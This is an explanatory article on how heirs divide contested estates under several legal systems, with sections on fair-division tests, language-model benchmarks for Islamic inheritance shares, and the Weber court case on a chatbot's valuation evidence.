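# AI assistance in dividing inherited property among heirs who disagree

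## What heirs divide, why they disagree, and who can help

When someone dies and leaves property to several people, they have to divide the estate, which is everything the dead person owned and owed. An heir is a person entitled to part of the estate, whether by will or by law. Dividing it requires a list of assets, a fraction for each heir, a value for each asset and a proposal for who takes what, and then either the heirs' consent or a court's order. Lawyers, notaries, mediators and relatives have long done this work, and software now does parts of it. Programs compute legal shares, estimate what a house would sell for and search for divisions that every heir would rate as fair. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, will give advice to anyone who describes a family dispute. Heirs often want incompatible things,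 so a tool that helps one heir may disadvantage another.

### From death to division

In England, a personal representative manages the estate. This is either an executor, whom the deceased chose in a will, or an administrator, who does the same job when there is no executor. According to *Dealing with the estate of someone who's died*, the British government's guide, the representative is legally responsible for the assets from the date of death until they have all passed to the beneficiaries. During that time, the representative pays debts and taxes and may sell a house. The heirs get what remains, divided as the will directs or, if there is no will, by default rules that favor the closest relatives.

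Under German law, heirs own the estate jointly from the moment of death. Their default shares depend on how they are related to the deceased. In an example from the European e-Justice Portal's *Succession Germany*, a daughter takes half and the three children of her dead brother split the other half, a sixth each. Those fractions apply to the estate as a whole, so no heir can sell even the car without the others' agreement. The factsheet calls this a "forced community" and "usually very inconvenient". Any heir can ask to end it, unless the will forbids division for a time, for instance to keep a family business running. If the deceased appointed an executor, the executor then divides the estate. Otherwise the heirs must agree. They can ask a notary to mediate, but according to the German public-service FIM Portal, any one of them can make that procedure fail, leaving only a lawsuit. The process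 is similar in Belgium. Van Geel and Van Goidsenhoven (2026), in *Private Wealth 2026*, report that mediation is increasingly common there, and that when it fails, the court first appoints a notary to rule on the dispute.

In the United States, much of the fighting is over land that relatives own together. Sternecky (2026), in testimony for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, explained how the commission's act on such property works. If one co-owner wants to sell, the others get notice, an appraisal and the first chance to buy. If they don't buy, the court must divide the land physically where that is feasible, and orders a sale only where it isn't. The Illinois version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *755 ILCS 75/9*, lists what a judge must consider, including whether the parcels would be worth materially less than the whole and how attached a co-owner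 is to the place. West (2025) describes a Texas court considering seven such factors before dividing a wooded tract over the objection of a co-owner named Atkinson, who had a sentimental attachment to the land but no evidence that splitting it would lower its total value.

### Four questions in one quarrel

Researchers examined 32 English inheritance cases from 2014 and found that most of the conflicts were between members of the same generation, as they describe in The Conversation's *Why families fight over inheritances and how to avoid it*. Sibling rivalry is too general an explanation to be of much use to a helper, because siblings can disagree about four different questions.

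Heirs may disagree about what each is entitled to, meaning the fraction of the estate that a will or the law gives them. A will does not always settle this. Belgian law reserves minimum shares for close relatives whatever the will says, and Van Geel and Van Goidsenhoven report that most estate disputes there arise when a child or the surviving spouse does not comply with those rules. In Germany, if a mother leaves her entire €100,000 estate to her husband, her daughter can still claim €25,000 from him under the usual marital property regime. English courts can enforce a promise, so a son who worked on the farm because his parents said it would be his may have a claim to it even if the will leaves him out. At least in principle, someone who knows the law and the facts can work out the answers to such questions.

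An asset's market value is the price it would fetch if sold, and its subjective value is what it is worth to a particular heir, including memories and use. The two can differ greatly for a childhood home. Even monetary value depends on the valuation method. If a German testator gave one heir the right to take over the farm, the law presumes that the farm is valued at the capitalized value of its expected yield, regardless of what a buyer might pay for the land.

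Heirs who agree on their shares and on what the property is worth may still both want the house. The English researchers single out the family home as hard to share, especially when one child still lives there and would need a mortgage to pay the siblings. A working farm is even harder to share, because parents usually want it kept whole.

Heirs may also disagree about whether equal shares are fair, and a better appraisal or a closer reading of the will may not help them agree.

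### The child who stayed

In October 2026 a woman wrote to an American advice columnist about her sister, and MarketWatch published the letter as *My sister moved in with our mother, 78, and says she deserves* (2026). The mother is still alive, but many families have the same argument after a death. The sister, a 52-year-old nurse, moved in after the mother fell. She cooks, manages the medications and paperwork, and has turned down overtime and a move into management. The mother owns a house worth $925,000 and has $480,000 in savings and investments. Her present plan would give each of her three children about $468,000. The sister wants the house. If the mother leaves it to her and the other two children split the rest, they would get $240,000 each. The letter writer suggested that the mother pay the sister under a formal caregiver agreement, but the sister called the idea insulting.

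Belgian law would treat these three alike, because it aims for mathematical equality among the children of the deceased. *Inheritance disputes between full or half siblings*, on researchportal.be, describes a research project, under way since 2022, on whether judges should be able to correct the result. In its example, which is very close to the letter, two children receive the same amount, though only one of them looked after the parent for years and so spared the estate the cost of home care.

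Under German law, when children inherit under the default rules, one who cared for the deceased over a long period can demand a larger share, provided nobody has already paid for the work. The size of this adjustment depends on how long and how intensive the care was and on the value of the estate. Suppose three children inherit €300,000 and the caregiver's adjustment is €60,000. Subtracting the adjustment first leaves €240,000, or €80,000 for each child, so the caregiver receives €140,000 in total.

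It is harder to say whether she deserves it. Robeyns (2024), in *Limiting lifetime inheritances and gifts*, grants that a child who bears a heavy burden of care might be seen as morally deserving of an inheritance, but doubts that a bequest is the best way to recognize the work. The state could pay for care instead. One could also regard the care as the child's return for her own upbringing, though Robeyns sees a weakness in this view because all the siblings were brought up and only one is giving care in return. Or care could be treated as work and paid a wage while it is being done, which is more or less what the nurse found insulting.

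Other families settle among themselves how caregiving should affect the inheritance. In *What motivates informal caregivers of people with dementia (PWD)*, an interview study, one caregiver recounts that a brother and sister who lived far away gave up their shares of the mother's only asset in return for the care. Using Chinese survey data, Chen and Ji (2024), in *Influence of child structure and means of eldercare on equitable distribution*, found that people who chose to rely on family for care in old age were less willing to divide property equally. This is a correlation and doesn't show what a particular parent would think fair. Stum (2019), in *A Fairness Lens to Later-Life Planning*, draws on a small study of parents and adult children from the same families and warns that differing views on matters such as paying family caregivers can lead people to avoid planning. A program that starts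 by asking for each heir's legal fraction favors the view that legal shares are the fair starting point, perhaps without its designers noticing.

### Four tests of a fair division

Once each heir's fraction is fixed, exact criteria can be used to judge whether a division is fair. Suppose Anna and Ben inherit a piano, a painting and a watch in equal parts. Each heir divides 100 points among the objects according to how much they value each one. Anna gives the piano 60, the painting 25 and the watch 15. Ben gives them 40, 55 and 5.

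A division is proportional if each heir gets at least their entitlement, here 50 points, by their own valuation. It is envy-free if neither heir prefers the other's share. It is equitable, in the technical sense, if each heir values their share at the same fraction of the whole. It is efficient if no change could benefit one heir without hurting another.

| Anna gets | Ben gets | Points (Anna, Ben) | Proportional | Envy-free | Equitable | Efficient |
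|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | painting, watch | 60, 60 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| piano, watch | painting | 75, 55 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| painting, watch | piano | 40, 40 | no | no | yes | no |
| everything | nothing | 100, 0 | no | no | no | yes |

Moving the watch to Anna breaks only equitability. Ben still prefers his painting to her pile, which he rates at 45, but she now does much better out of the estate than he does. In the third row, the heirs come out exactly equal, but each would rather have the other's share. The last row shows how little efficiency guarantees by itself.

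The proportional and envy-free columns in the table always agree. This is true for any two heirs with equal entitlements, as *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families* (2016) notes, so long as each heir values a pile at the sum of its items' values. With three heirs, the two tests can give different results. A third heir, Clara, might value her own share at 35 percent of the estate, which is more than a third, and still envy Anna, whose share she values at 50 percent.

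Unequal entitlements change the results. If the will leaves Anna two thirds, the first row fails because her 60 points fall short of 66.7, while the second row passes. The test for envy changes too. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019), which uses inheritance as a leading example, compares shares relative to each heir's entitlement. In the first row, Anna's 60 points divided by two thirds is 90, and the 40 points she sees in Ben's pile divided by one third is 120, so by this measure she envies him.

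*Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) describes an experiment in which Herreiner and Puppe asked people to agree on a division of indivisible goods within a time limit. They chose equitable and efficient divisions far more often than envy-free ones. This gives designers some reason to care about equitability, but testing for it means comparing valuations that the heirs report themselves, and an heir can misstate them.

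When two heirs inherit a single house, no division is equitable, as *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) points out, and none is envy-free if both want the house. Theorists have responded with looser tests. Under "envy-freeness up to one item", Ben's complaint counts only if he would still envy Anna after one object were removed from her share. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) reports that for desirable objects such a division always exists, even when the heirs have unequal entitlements. But this is little help to an heir, since giving Anna the house and Ben nothing passes the test once the house is removed from the comparison. Families in that position need money to change hands, either through a sale or through a buyout, in which one heir keeps the house and pays the others for their shares.

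### Whose helper?

Lawyers and economists call someone who acts on behalf and in the interest of another person an agent, and that other person the principal. An adviser to one heir has one principal and may push for that heir as hard as the law allows. An executor's tool, such as a program that drafts the inventory and accounts, follows the instructions of someone who is looking after property for other people. According to *Dealing with the estate of someone who's died*, the final accounts go to the main beneficiaries for approval and signature, which gives them some check on both the executor and the tool.

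A neutral helps all sides without representing any of them. Mediators are the most familiar example. Giannotti reports in the magazine *Spear's* that families are turning to them earlier in inheritance claims, which often involve grief and old tensions as well as law. Some software is intended for the same role. The CREA3 Project's *Deliverable 2.3* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 60 judges, lawyers, notaries and mediators to lay the groundwork for a European platform that would use algorithms and a conversational interface to divide assets in divorce and inheritance. Finally, a decision-maker can impose a result. This is usually a judge, but a German testator can choose a third party to divide the estate, and that person's decision binds the heirs unless it is evidently inequitable.

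Suppose the mother in the letter has died under her present plan, which leaves equal thirds, and a helper tells the nurse, "You could ask for the house." If the helper is her own adviser, the
suggestion is proper, and leaving it out might be a failure. A good adviser would add that the house is worth about $457,000 more than her third, and that she would owe her brother and sister the difference while earning $78,000 a year.

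If the executor's software sends her the same sentence privately, it influences the division of property that the executor is holding for all three. The software could properly tell the executor that any of the heirs may ask for the house, and what the others would then have to receive. A mediator could put the option to all of them together. Mediators do talk to people separately, but it is wrong to coach one heir toward a claim while the other two believe that the helper favors nobody. It would be worse for a judge to send the sentence, since the judge would be suggesting a claim and then ruling on it. Professional rules attach different duties to each of these roles. A chat program can move between them with no visible change, because the text box looks the same whether the person typing is the executor or an aggrieved brother.

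### People who are not in the conversation

The deceased cannot correct anyone's account of what they wanted, so a helper has to check whether they left instructions before taking the heirs' word. Even a living parent can be left out of the discussion. The columnist who answered the letter, Quentin Fottrell, complained that the mother seemed "a silent witness" to a debate about her own money. That was slightly unfair to the letter writer, who had reported her mother saying in private that she did not want to choose between her children and did not want to be a burden. Her remark about being a burden could be a reason to give the nurse the house, or a reason to worry about why the mother might agree to it.

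Children inherit too, often in place of a parent who has died, like the three grandchildren with a sixth each. They cannot bargain for themselves. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Succession Belgium*, a Belgian court may have to intervene when an estate passes to minors. German law postpones the partition if the shares depend on the birth of a co-heir.

Heirs cannot cancel a creditor's claim by agreeing among themselves. In Germany, heirs inherit the debts along with the assets, and may have to pay them with their own money unless they use a procedure to limit their liability. They generally have six weeks after learning of the inheritance to refuse it. In England, *Dealing with the estate of someone who's died* instructs the representative to place a notice in The Gazette, the official journal, and give creditors two months to come forward before distributing anything. A representative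 who distributes the assets sooner, even if all the heirs agree on the split, may have to pay a late claim personally if the estate can no longer cover it.

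## Calculating each heir's legal share: language models and Islamic inheritance law

Of the questions heirs disagree about, the size of each legal share seems the one a computer is best suited to answer. Islamic inheritance law is a good test of this. It gives certain relatives fixed fractions of the estate, many of them stated in the Quran, and has rules for when the fractions don't add up to one. Most cases have one right answer once the family is known and a school of law is chosen, so researchers can mark a language model's answers right or wrong.

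### From a list of relatives to a set of fractions

The calculation starts with a list of the surviving relatives. Some of them inherit nothing because a nearer relative excludes them, a rule jurists call *hajb*, or blocking. For example, a son blocks the dead person's brothers and uncles.

The heirs with fixed fractions take their shares next. A husband takes half if his wife left no children and a quarter if she did. A wife takes a quarter if her husband left no children and an eighth if he did. A mother takes a sixth if there are children. An only daughter with no brothers takes half, and two or more daughters share two thirds. Whatever remains goes to the residuary heirs, mostly relatives through the male line, in a strict order of priority that starts with the sons. Daughters who inherit alongside sons share in this remainder, each receiving half as much as a son.

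Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband, two full sisters and $168,000 after debts. None of the three is blocked from inheriting. The husband is entitled to 1/2 and the sisters to 2/3 between them, which makes 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6. Those shares would total $196,000, which is $28,000 more than she left. The remedy, called *'awl*, reduces every share in the same proportion. The numerators stay the same and their sum, 7, becomes the new denominator, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. He receives $72,000 and each sister receives $48,000.

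Sometimes the fixed fractions leave a surplus and there is no residuary heir to take it. For example, a mother with 1/6 and a daughter with 1/2 leave a third of the estate unassigned. Under the rule called *radd*, they divide the surplus in proportion to their shares, so the mother ends up with 1/4 of the estate and the daughter with 3/4.

Larger families need several of these steps at once. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of someone who left two full brothers, five full sisters, a paternal grandfather and four daughters of a son's son. The four great-granddaughters share 2/3 of the estate and the grandfather takes 1/6. The brothers and sisters share the last sixth, with each brother receiving twice as much as each sister. Dividing the estate into 54 equal units avoids fractions of fractions. The grandfather and each great-granddaughter receive nine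 units, each brother receives two and each sister receives one.

### The multiple-choice tests of 2025

The first large comparison of language models on such cases was a competition called QIAS (Question-and-Answer in Islamic Studies Assessment). Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) report in *QIAS 2025* that 44 teams took part in the development phase and 18 reached the final test. The inheritance questions came from fatwas, scholars' answers to questions from the public, on the website IslamWeb. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%.

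*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) compares seven models on 1,000 of these questions, half of them easy and half advanced. OpenAI's o3 got 93.4% right and Google's Gemini 2.5 got 90.6%. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 86.8% on the easy questions but only 61.2% on the advanced ones. The other four models scored below 50%, including two built for Arabic, Fanar and ALLaM. The versions tested were small, so size may explain part of the gap. Still, specializing in Arabic doesn't seem to be enough. *Jais 2* (2026) introduces another family of Arabic models, but in its evaluation the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B came out ahead on inheritance.

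AlDahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, put the same questions to o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 and took the majority answer. Individually, the models scored between 87.9% and 88.4% on the final test, while the majority answer scored 92.7% and took third place in the competition. If the three models' mistakes had been independent, two or more would have been wrong together on only about 4% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on 7.3%, so the models tend to get the same questions wrong. A family that gets the same answer from three chatbots therefore has less confirmation than it might think.

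Extra training had mixed results in the same experiments. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.1% to 86.6% but lowered one Gemini model's from 91.5% to 74.6%. AlDahoul and Zaki suspect that the training examples, which gave only the letter of the correct choice, disrupted the Gemini model's step-by-step reasoning.

A model can also choose the right multiple-choice answer but explain the law incorrectly. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* examined the explanations that accompanied 40 correct answers and found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's and 47% of LLaMA's. In one, LLaMA cited a saying of the Prophet that does not exist. Gemini's explanations for its correct answers were consistently sound. Explanations matter in a dispute because an heir who disagrees with a share will want to see the reason for it, and may take that reason to a scholar or a lawyer.

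### Marking the working

MAWARITH, released in March 2026, requires a model to produce the whole solution instead of answering multiple-choice questions. It contains 12,500 cases in Arabic, 500 of them kept for testing. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 30% of the weight on finding the right heirs, 30% on their initial shares, 10% on recognizing whether *'awl* or *radd* applies, and 30% on the final distribution.

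Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.901. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 0.328 and 0.437. Gemini's score includes partial credit, so it is higher than the proportion of cases it got entirely right. It identified the heirs perfectly in 390 of the 500 cases. In 373 of those it also assigned the shares correctly, and in 372 it chose the right adjustment as well. So about a quarter of its answers had a mistake in the first three steps.

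The marking is also lenient. The published rule accepts any share within 0.1 of the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer of one eighth is accepted when the correct share is one sixth. On the $168,000 estate, an answer could give an heir $16,800 too little and still be marked correct.

The organizers of QIAS used MAWARITH for a second competition in 2026, and Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, give the results. Sixteen teams took part, of which these six had the highest scores among those that described their systems:

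| Team | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | small model supplied with similar solved cases | 0.935 |
| Simplicity | model lists the heirs, fixed rules do the rest | 0.931 |
| KMS | instructions to existing models | 0.916 |
| QU-NLP | very small model with special training | 0.907 |
| PSL | instructions to existing models | 0.898 |
| AGS-KSU | instructions to GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.84 |

The winning team, Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (*CVPD at QIAS 2026*, 2026), started from a model that scored only 0.347 on a set of practice cases. They used a rule-based program to generate and solve about 100,000 inheritance cases. For each new question, their system looked up the most similar cases and gave them to the model as a guide. Mouhoub and Bouchekif (2026) of the PSL team compared models in *Which Models Perform Better in Inheritance Reasoning?* and found commercial models more reliable than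 open ones at applying the exclusion rules, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the best.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this is weak evidence about which model knows more law, because the teams used different instructions and the scoring depends on a rigid output format. On the older multiple-choice questions, *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.0% for GPT-5 and 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, both close to the 93.4% that o3 scored in 2025. Models released since then may well do better.

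### The mother who disappears

Most of the serious errors happen when models decide who inherits, before any arithmetic. Across 500 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly excluded 77 heirs and wrongly admitted 66. Weaker models were more likely to admit people wrongly. LLaMA sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though the deceased had a son. In the winning system of 2026, exclusion rules that span several generations accounted for 42% of the remaining errors, and arithmetic with fractions for 31%.

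Some models misread the question. In the case with the four great-granddaughters, the Arabic phrase for "four daughters of a son's son" led some of them to list four daughters of a son and, separately, a son. A son would block the brothers, the sisters and the granddaughters, so applying the rules correctly to this misread family would give the nonexistent son everything except the grandfather's sixth.

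One question in the 2025 tests concerned a man who left a son, his mother and his paternal grandmother. Fanar answered that the son excluded everyone else, but the mother was due a sixth of the estate. On an estate of $168,000, the error would give her $28,000 share to the son.

If the woman in the earlier example leaves a mother as well as a husband and two sisters, the mother is entitled to a sixth. The fractions then add up to 8/6, so the denominator becomes 8.

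| Heir | With the mother | Mother wrongly excluded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | $63,000 | $72,000 | +$9,000 |
| Each sister | $42,000 | $48,000 | +$6,000 |
| Mother | $21,000 | $0 | −$21,000 |

The second set of figures also adds up to $168,000, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake. The mistake shifts money from the mother to all the other heirs. If she isn't the one using the program, the people reading its answer have no financial reason to question it.

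Arithmetic errors still occur, at least in small models. In 2025 ALLaM correctly assigned a widow an eighth of 24,000 but calculated this as 6,000 instead of 3,000. An heir could catch that error with a calculator, but would need to know the law to notice that a model had wrongly excluded a mother.

### Why not just use a calculator?

Ordinary software can already do the legal calculation. The answers in MAWARITH come from Almawarith, an online inheritance calculator in which the user selects the relatives from a list and enters how many there are of each. The researchers then rewrote the cases as ordinary Arabic questions, and specialists added explanations. With the right relatives entered, the calculator would score perfectly because it supplied the answers. In effect, these tests measure how closely a large language model can match the output of a much simpler program.

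A language model adds the ability to read a family's own description of itself. The Simplicity team divided the work accordingly, using a commercial model to extract the heirs from the text and fixed rules to handle the blocking, the shares and the final calculation. Its score of 0.931 almost matched the winner's. Fixed rules don't make random arithmetic errors, so the missing points presumably came mostly from misread cases.

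Fanar-Sadiq, a public question-answering service from Qatar, has a similar design. A language model identifies the type of each question and passes inheritance cases to a calculator with 27 inputs. Abbas and colleagues compared the calculator's results with the shares stated in real fatwas, using GPT-5 as the judge. They matched in 802 of 883 cases. A second run, which used a different method of extracting and judging the cases, produced 747 matches out of 884. Because the results differed between runs, some of the apparent errors may come from how GPT-5 read the fatwas.

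The complete service did less well, scoring 72.2% on the multiple-choice questions, well behind GPT-5. Its developers think it often computes the shares correctly and then picks the wrong option from the list. Questions can also fail to reach the calculator, because the component that sorts them into nine types is right about 90% of the time. A family with a straightforward question could avoid both problems by filling in the calculator's form directly, provided they know what to enter.

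### The son nobody mentions

Even a perfect calculator relies on what the user types in. Suppose the woman with the husband and two sisters also had a son from an earlier marriage. The son would block the sisters from inheriting, cut the husband's share to a quarter and take the rest. The husband should then receive $42,000 and the son $126,000. If the husband leaves the son out, the husband gets $72,000 and the sisters get $48,000 each. All three people in the conversation gain from the omission, which the software cannot detect.

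An honest user can make a similar mistake. In one of the MAWARITH cases, the deceased left both parents, four maternal half-sisters and some more distant relatives. The father blocks the half-sisters from inheriting, but under the majority view they still reduce the mother's share from a third to a sixth. A mother who leaves them off the form because they inherit nothing doubles her own share, from $28,000 to $56,000 on the same estate, at the father's expense. Some language models made the equivalent mistake by correctly excluding the half-sisters but failing to reduce the mother's share.

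Debts, bequests and the order in which relatives died also affect the result, and religion may too. One of the 2025 questions asked whether a Muslim son could inherit from his Christian father if the father had died before the son converted. He could, because neither was a Muslim at the time of death, but Gemini did not distinguish between converting before and after the death. In a real dispute, the son's brother might disagree about when he converted.

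A program that advises one heir may start from that heir's account, though it should ask about missing relatives. A program offered to the whole family needs information from more than one person. It could check the list of relatives with each heir separately, request civil records where they disagree, and show how each disputed entry changes the shares. The same applies to tools for other legal systems, including the legal chatbot on the European CREA platform.

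### Which law?

The schools of Islamic law disagree on some points, and the disagreements can change an heir's share by thousands of dollars. If a man leaves a wife and one full sister, the wife's quarter and the sister's half leave a quarter unassigned. On the usual view, a spouse does not share in *radd*, the redistribution of this surplus, so the sister gets $126,000 of the $168,000 and the wife gets $42,000. If the spouse does share in it, the wife's share becomes 1/3, or $56,000, and the sister's becomes 2/3. The 2026 competition accepted only the majority opinion as correct, so a high score does not prove that a model can calculate shares for a family that follows another opinion.

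Language models in 2025 had trouble with differences of opinion in Islamic law. Asked for the Maliki school's rule on an heir whose sex could not be determined, Gemini justified its answer with the Shafi'i school's rule. Models also tended to present the majority opinion as the only one. When a question asked whether a mother may favor one of her children, the answer was simply no. Expert reviewers would have preferred that it mention a minority view, attributed to Imam Ahmad, that parents may give more during their lifetime to a child who is, for example, very poor or ill. Omitting that view could decide a family's dispute about a sibling with special needs.

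Fanar-Sadiq's calculator does better when schools of Islamic law disagree, because it returns the competing distributions side by side. The heirs still have to choose between them themselves, and each can see which school would give them more. An ordinary chatbot is less likely to point out the uncertainty. On questions about Islamic law in general, *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found that commercial models gave fabricated content 22% of the time on average and declined to answer only about 3% of the time.

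National law may override all of this. Swaileh and colleagues note that the rules vary between civil codes as well as between schools, and that their system does not cover all the variants. The difference can be larger in countries with secular inheritance law. If a son and a daughter are the only heirs to the $168,000, the Islamic rules give him $112,000 and her $56,000. Belgian law, which treats children equally, would start from $84,000 each. A program that tells the brother that his sister's share is a third may have answered his religious question correctly, but if Belgian law governs the estate, she can claim $28,000 more. She may still prefer to follow the religious rule, but she needs to know both figures to make that decision.

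## Valuing what was left: the Weber trust case and automated appraisal

Even when each heir is due a third, little is settled until someone values the property. The heirs can hire an appraiser, look up an automated estimate or ask a chatbot, and each may have a reason to prefer a particular figure. In 2024 a New York judge had to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's figure as evidence in a dispute between an aunt and her nephew over a house in the Bahamas.

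### The house on Cat Island

Michael Weber died in December 2003. His sister Susan became the executor of his estate and then the trustee of a trust for his son, Owen. The trust's assets included a house on Cat Island, which made up about 16% of what it received from the estate. Susan kept the house until January 2022, when she sold it for $485,000. The trust paid for her travel to the house each year. She admitted that these trips were partly vacations and that she had kept the house partly for sentimental reasons. Owen argued that she should have sold the house at the start and invested the money.

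In *Matter of Weber* (2024), the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, which handles estates and trusts, rejected all of Owen's objections. He had to prove both that his aunt had acted improperly and that this had cost him money. To show the loss, his expert witness, Charles Ranson, assumed that the house had sold at the end of 2004 and left $250,000 to invest in a mutual fund, the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. Ranson then estimated how much that money would have grown.

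Judge Jonathan Schopf found faults unrelated to AI in nearly every step of Ranson's calculation. The trust did not own the house until 2008, so the calculation started more than three years too early. Ranson was not an expert in real estate and had no evidence that the house could have sold sooner. He assumed closing costs of $20,000, when they were actually $38,070, and his damages report left out the $485,000 that the sale brought in. He testified that he had skipped the standard analysis in his field, which would have required reviewing about 216 investment statements, because it was too expensive. Using Ranson's own figures, the judge calculated that keeping and then selling the house had earned the trust $174,077.76.

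### Three computers, three answers

Ranson had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model, to cross-check his calculations. On the stand he could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but he could not name a publication to support this. Ranson was partly at fault, since he could have saved the prompt.

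The judge then tried Copilot himself, asking what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard fund on December 31, 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on a second and a little more than $951,000 on a third. The judge acknowledged that the differences were small, about 0.3%, but objected to "the fact there are variations at all". The objection is reasonable here, because the fund's past returns are fixed and the answer should be the same every time. It would be a poor objection to an appraisal, since two competent appraisers can easily differ by more than 0.3%.

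The judge's experiment tested whether Copilot was consistent, which is easier to check than whether it was accurate. Even three identical answers would not have proved it right. The three answers it gave all imply growth of about 8.65% a year, but the judgment contains no figure calculated from the fund's actual returns to compare them with.

The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It replied that experts should verify its figures before their use in court, which the judge took as a sign that its developers recognized the need for human supervision. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, called this "a bit of a parlor trick". A chatbot generates remarks about its own reliability the same way it generates any other text, and a less reliable chatbot might reply more confidently.

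The judge then announced a rule that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before offering AI-generated evidence. The evidence should also go through a Frye hearing, in which a New York court decides whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method. He contrasted Copilot with DNA-analysis software, which the state's highest court had accepted after a hearing on its formulas and the peer-reviewed research behind it. Nobody had offered comparable evidence about Copilot.

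Since the judge had already rejected Ranson's figures, the result did not depend on this rule. It is unclear how far the rule extends. The judge's definition of AI covers any technology that uses machine learning to simulate human intelligence, which probably includes the programs that estimate house prices. But the duty to disclose applies to evidence that AI has "generated", and Ranson said he had used Copilot only for checking. A lawyer submitting a similar report could argue that the rule did not apply.

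### Was a special rule necessary?

Goldman thinks not. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot should have to hand over the questions for the same reason. On this view, the judge only needed to remind experts to disclose how they reached their results.

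Federal courts have used their general standard for expert witnesses, Rule 702, rather than a special rule. It requires sufficient facts and a reliable method. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a patent case, *Jackson v. NuVasive*, in which a judge used Rule 702 to exclude a damages estimate that depended heavily on outside data-analysis tools.

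Courts can also admit an expert's evidence under the same standard. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, an expert thought that a splitting maul was badly designed because only adhesive held its head to the handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head, and its answer matched his opinion. The judge let him testify because his opinion came from decades of experience joining different materials. Ranson also described his chatbot as a check, but he had done little sound work for it to confirm. The *Ferlito* opinion does not mention *Weber*, which was not binding on the federal court.

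Other cases have involved false citations. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) discusses *Weber* alongside a Minnesota case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which the court excluded an expert on deepfakes whose declaration cited two articles that did not exist. The court objected to his failure to check the results, not to his use of AI as such.

The case for a new rule is stronger when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert. If a brother hands the judge an online estimate of his mother's house, there is no appraiser to cross-examine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, concluded that Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI, and drafted Rule 707 for output offered without one. In May 2026 it decided to study the draft further. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert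 to explain how the system produced its output. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Even then, it would not apply directly in state courts, where most inheritance disputes are heard.

In New York, *Weber* remains one trial court's view. *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* (New York Law Journal, 2025) notes that the decision on its face governs only Surrogate's Court practice, but advises lawyers in all the state's courts to prepare for similar demands. A year later, *AI in New York Litigation* (Pavlus, Berman and Downs) reported that the state still had no general rule on lawyers' use of AI. The court system had proposed a rule that would not require lawyers to disclose AI use when filing papers, while a state senate bill would require it. Both proposals mainly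 concern drafting court papers, so neither clearly settles what an expert must disclose about a calculation.

### One house at two prices

Even with better disclosure, heirs would have the same reason to argue over valuations. Suppose three siblings inherit a house in equal shares and one wants to keep it. One appraiser values it at $450,000 and another at $510,000. The sibling who keeps the house has to pay the others for their two thirds.

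| Value used | Keeper pays | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $480,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| $510,000 | $340,000 | $170,000 |

Using the high appraisal instead of the low one costs the keeper $40,000 more and gives each of her siblings $20,000 more. If she pays them based on the low appraisal and then sells the house for $510,000, she ends up with $210,000 before costs, while they have $150,000 each.

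If the heirs agree in advance to the obvious compromise of averaging two appraisals (the middle row), each side has a reason to hire an appraiser who will give an extreme value. If the keeper finds one who says $420,000 instead of $450,000, the average falls by $15,000 and she saves $10,000, which may be more than the appraisal costs.

Both appraisers could also be right. The house might have been worth $450,000 when the mother died and $510,000 two years later, when the siblings agreed on a buyout. The siblings then have to decide which value to use, and whoever is keeping the house will probably favor the earlier, lower one.

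The conflict is worse if the sibling who wants the house is also the executor and chooses the appraiser. Software that helps her act as executor should not help her look for a low valuation. A neutral tool could prompt the siblings to agree on the appraiser, the date and the treatment of repairs before anyone sees a figure. Ideally they would agree before they know who will keep the house, although in many families everyone already knows.

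### Estimating a house without visiting it

An automated valuation model estimates a property's price from data, without anyone visiting it. The best-known example in the United States is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for more than 110 million homes. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* describes a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, that combines county and tax records with data from the listing services that real estate agents use. Its inputs include location, floor area, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, earlier sales, tax assessments and market trends. If the home is for sale, the model also uses the asking price and the listing description.

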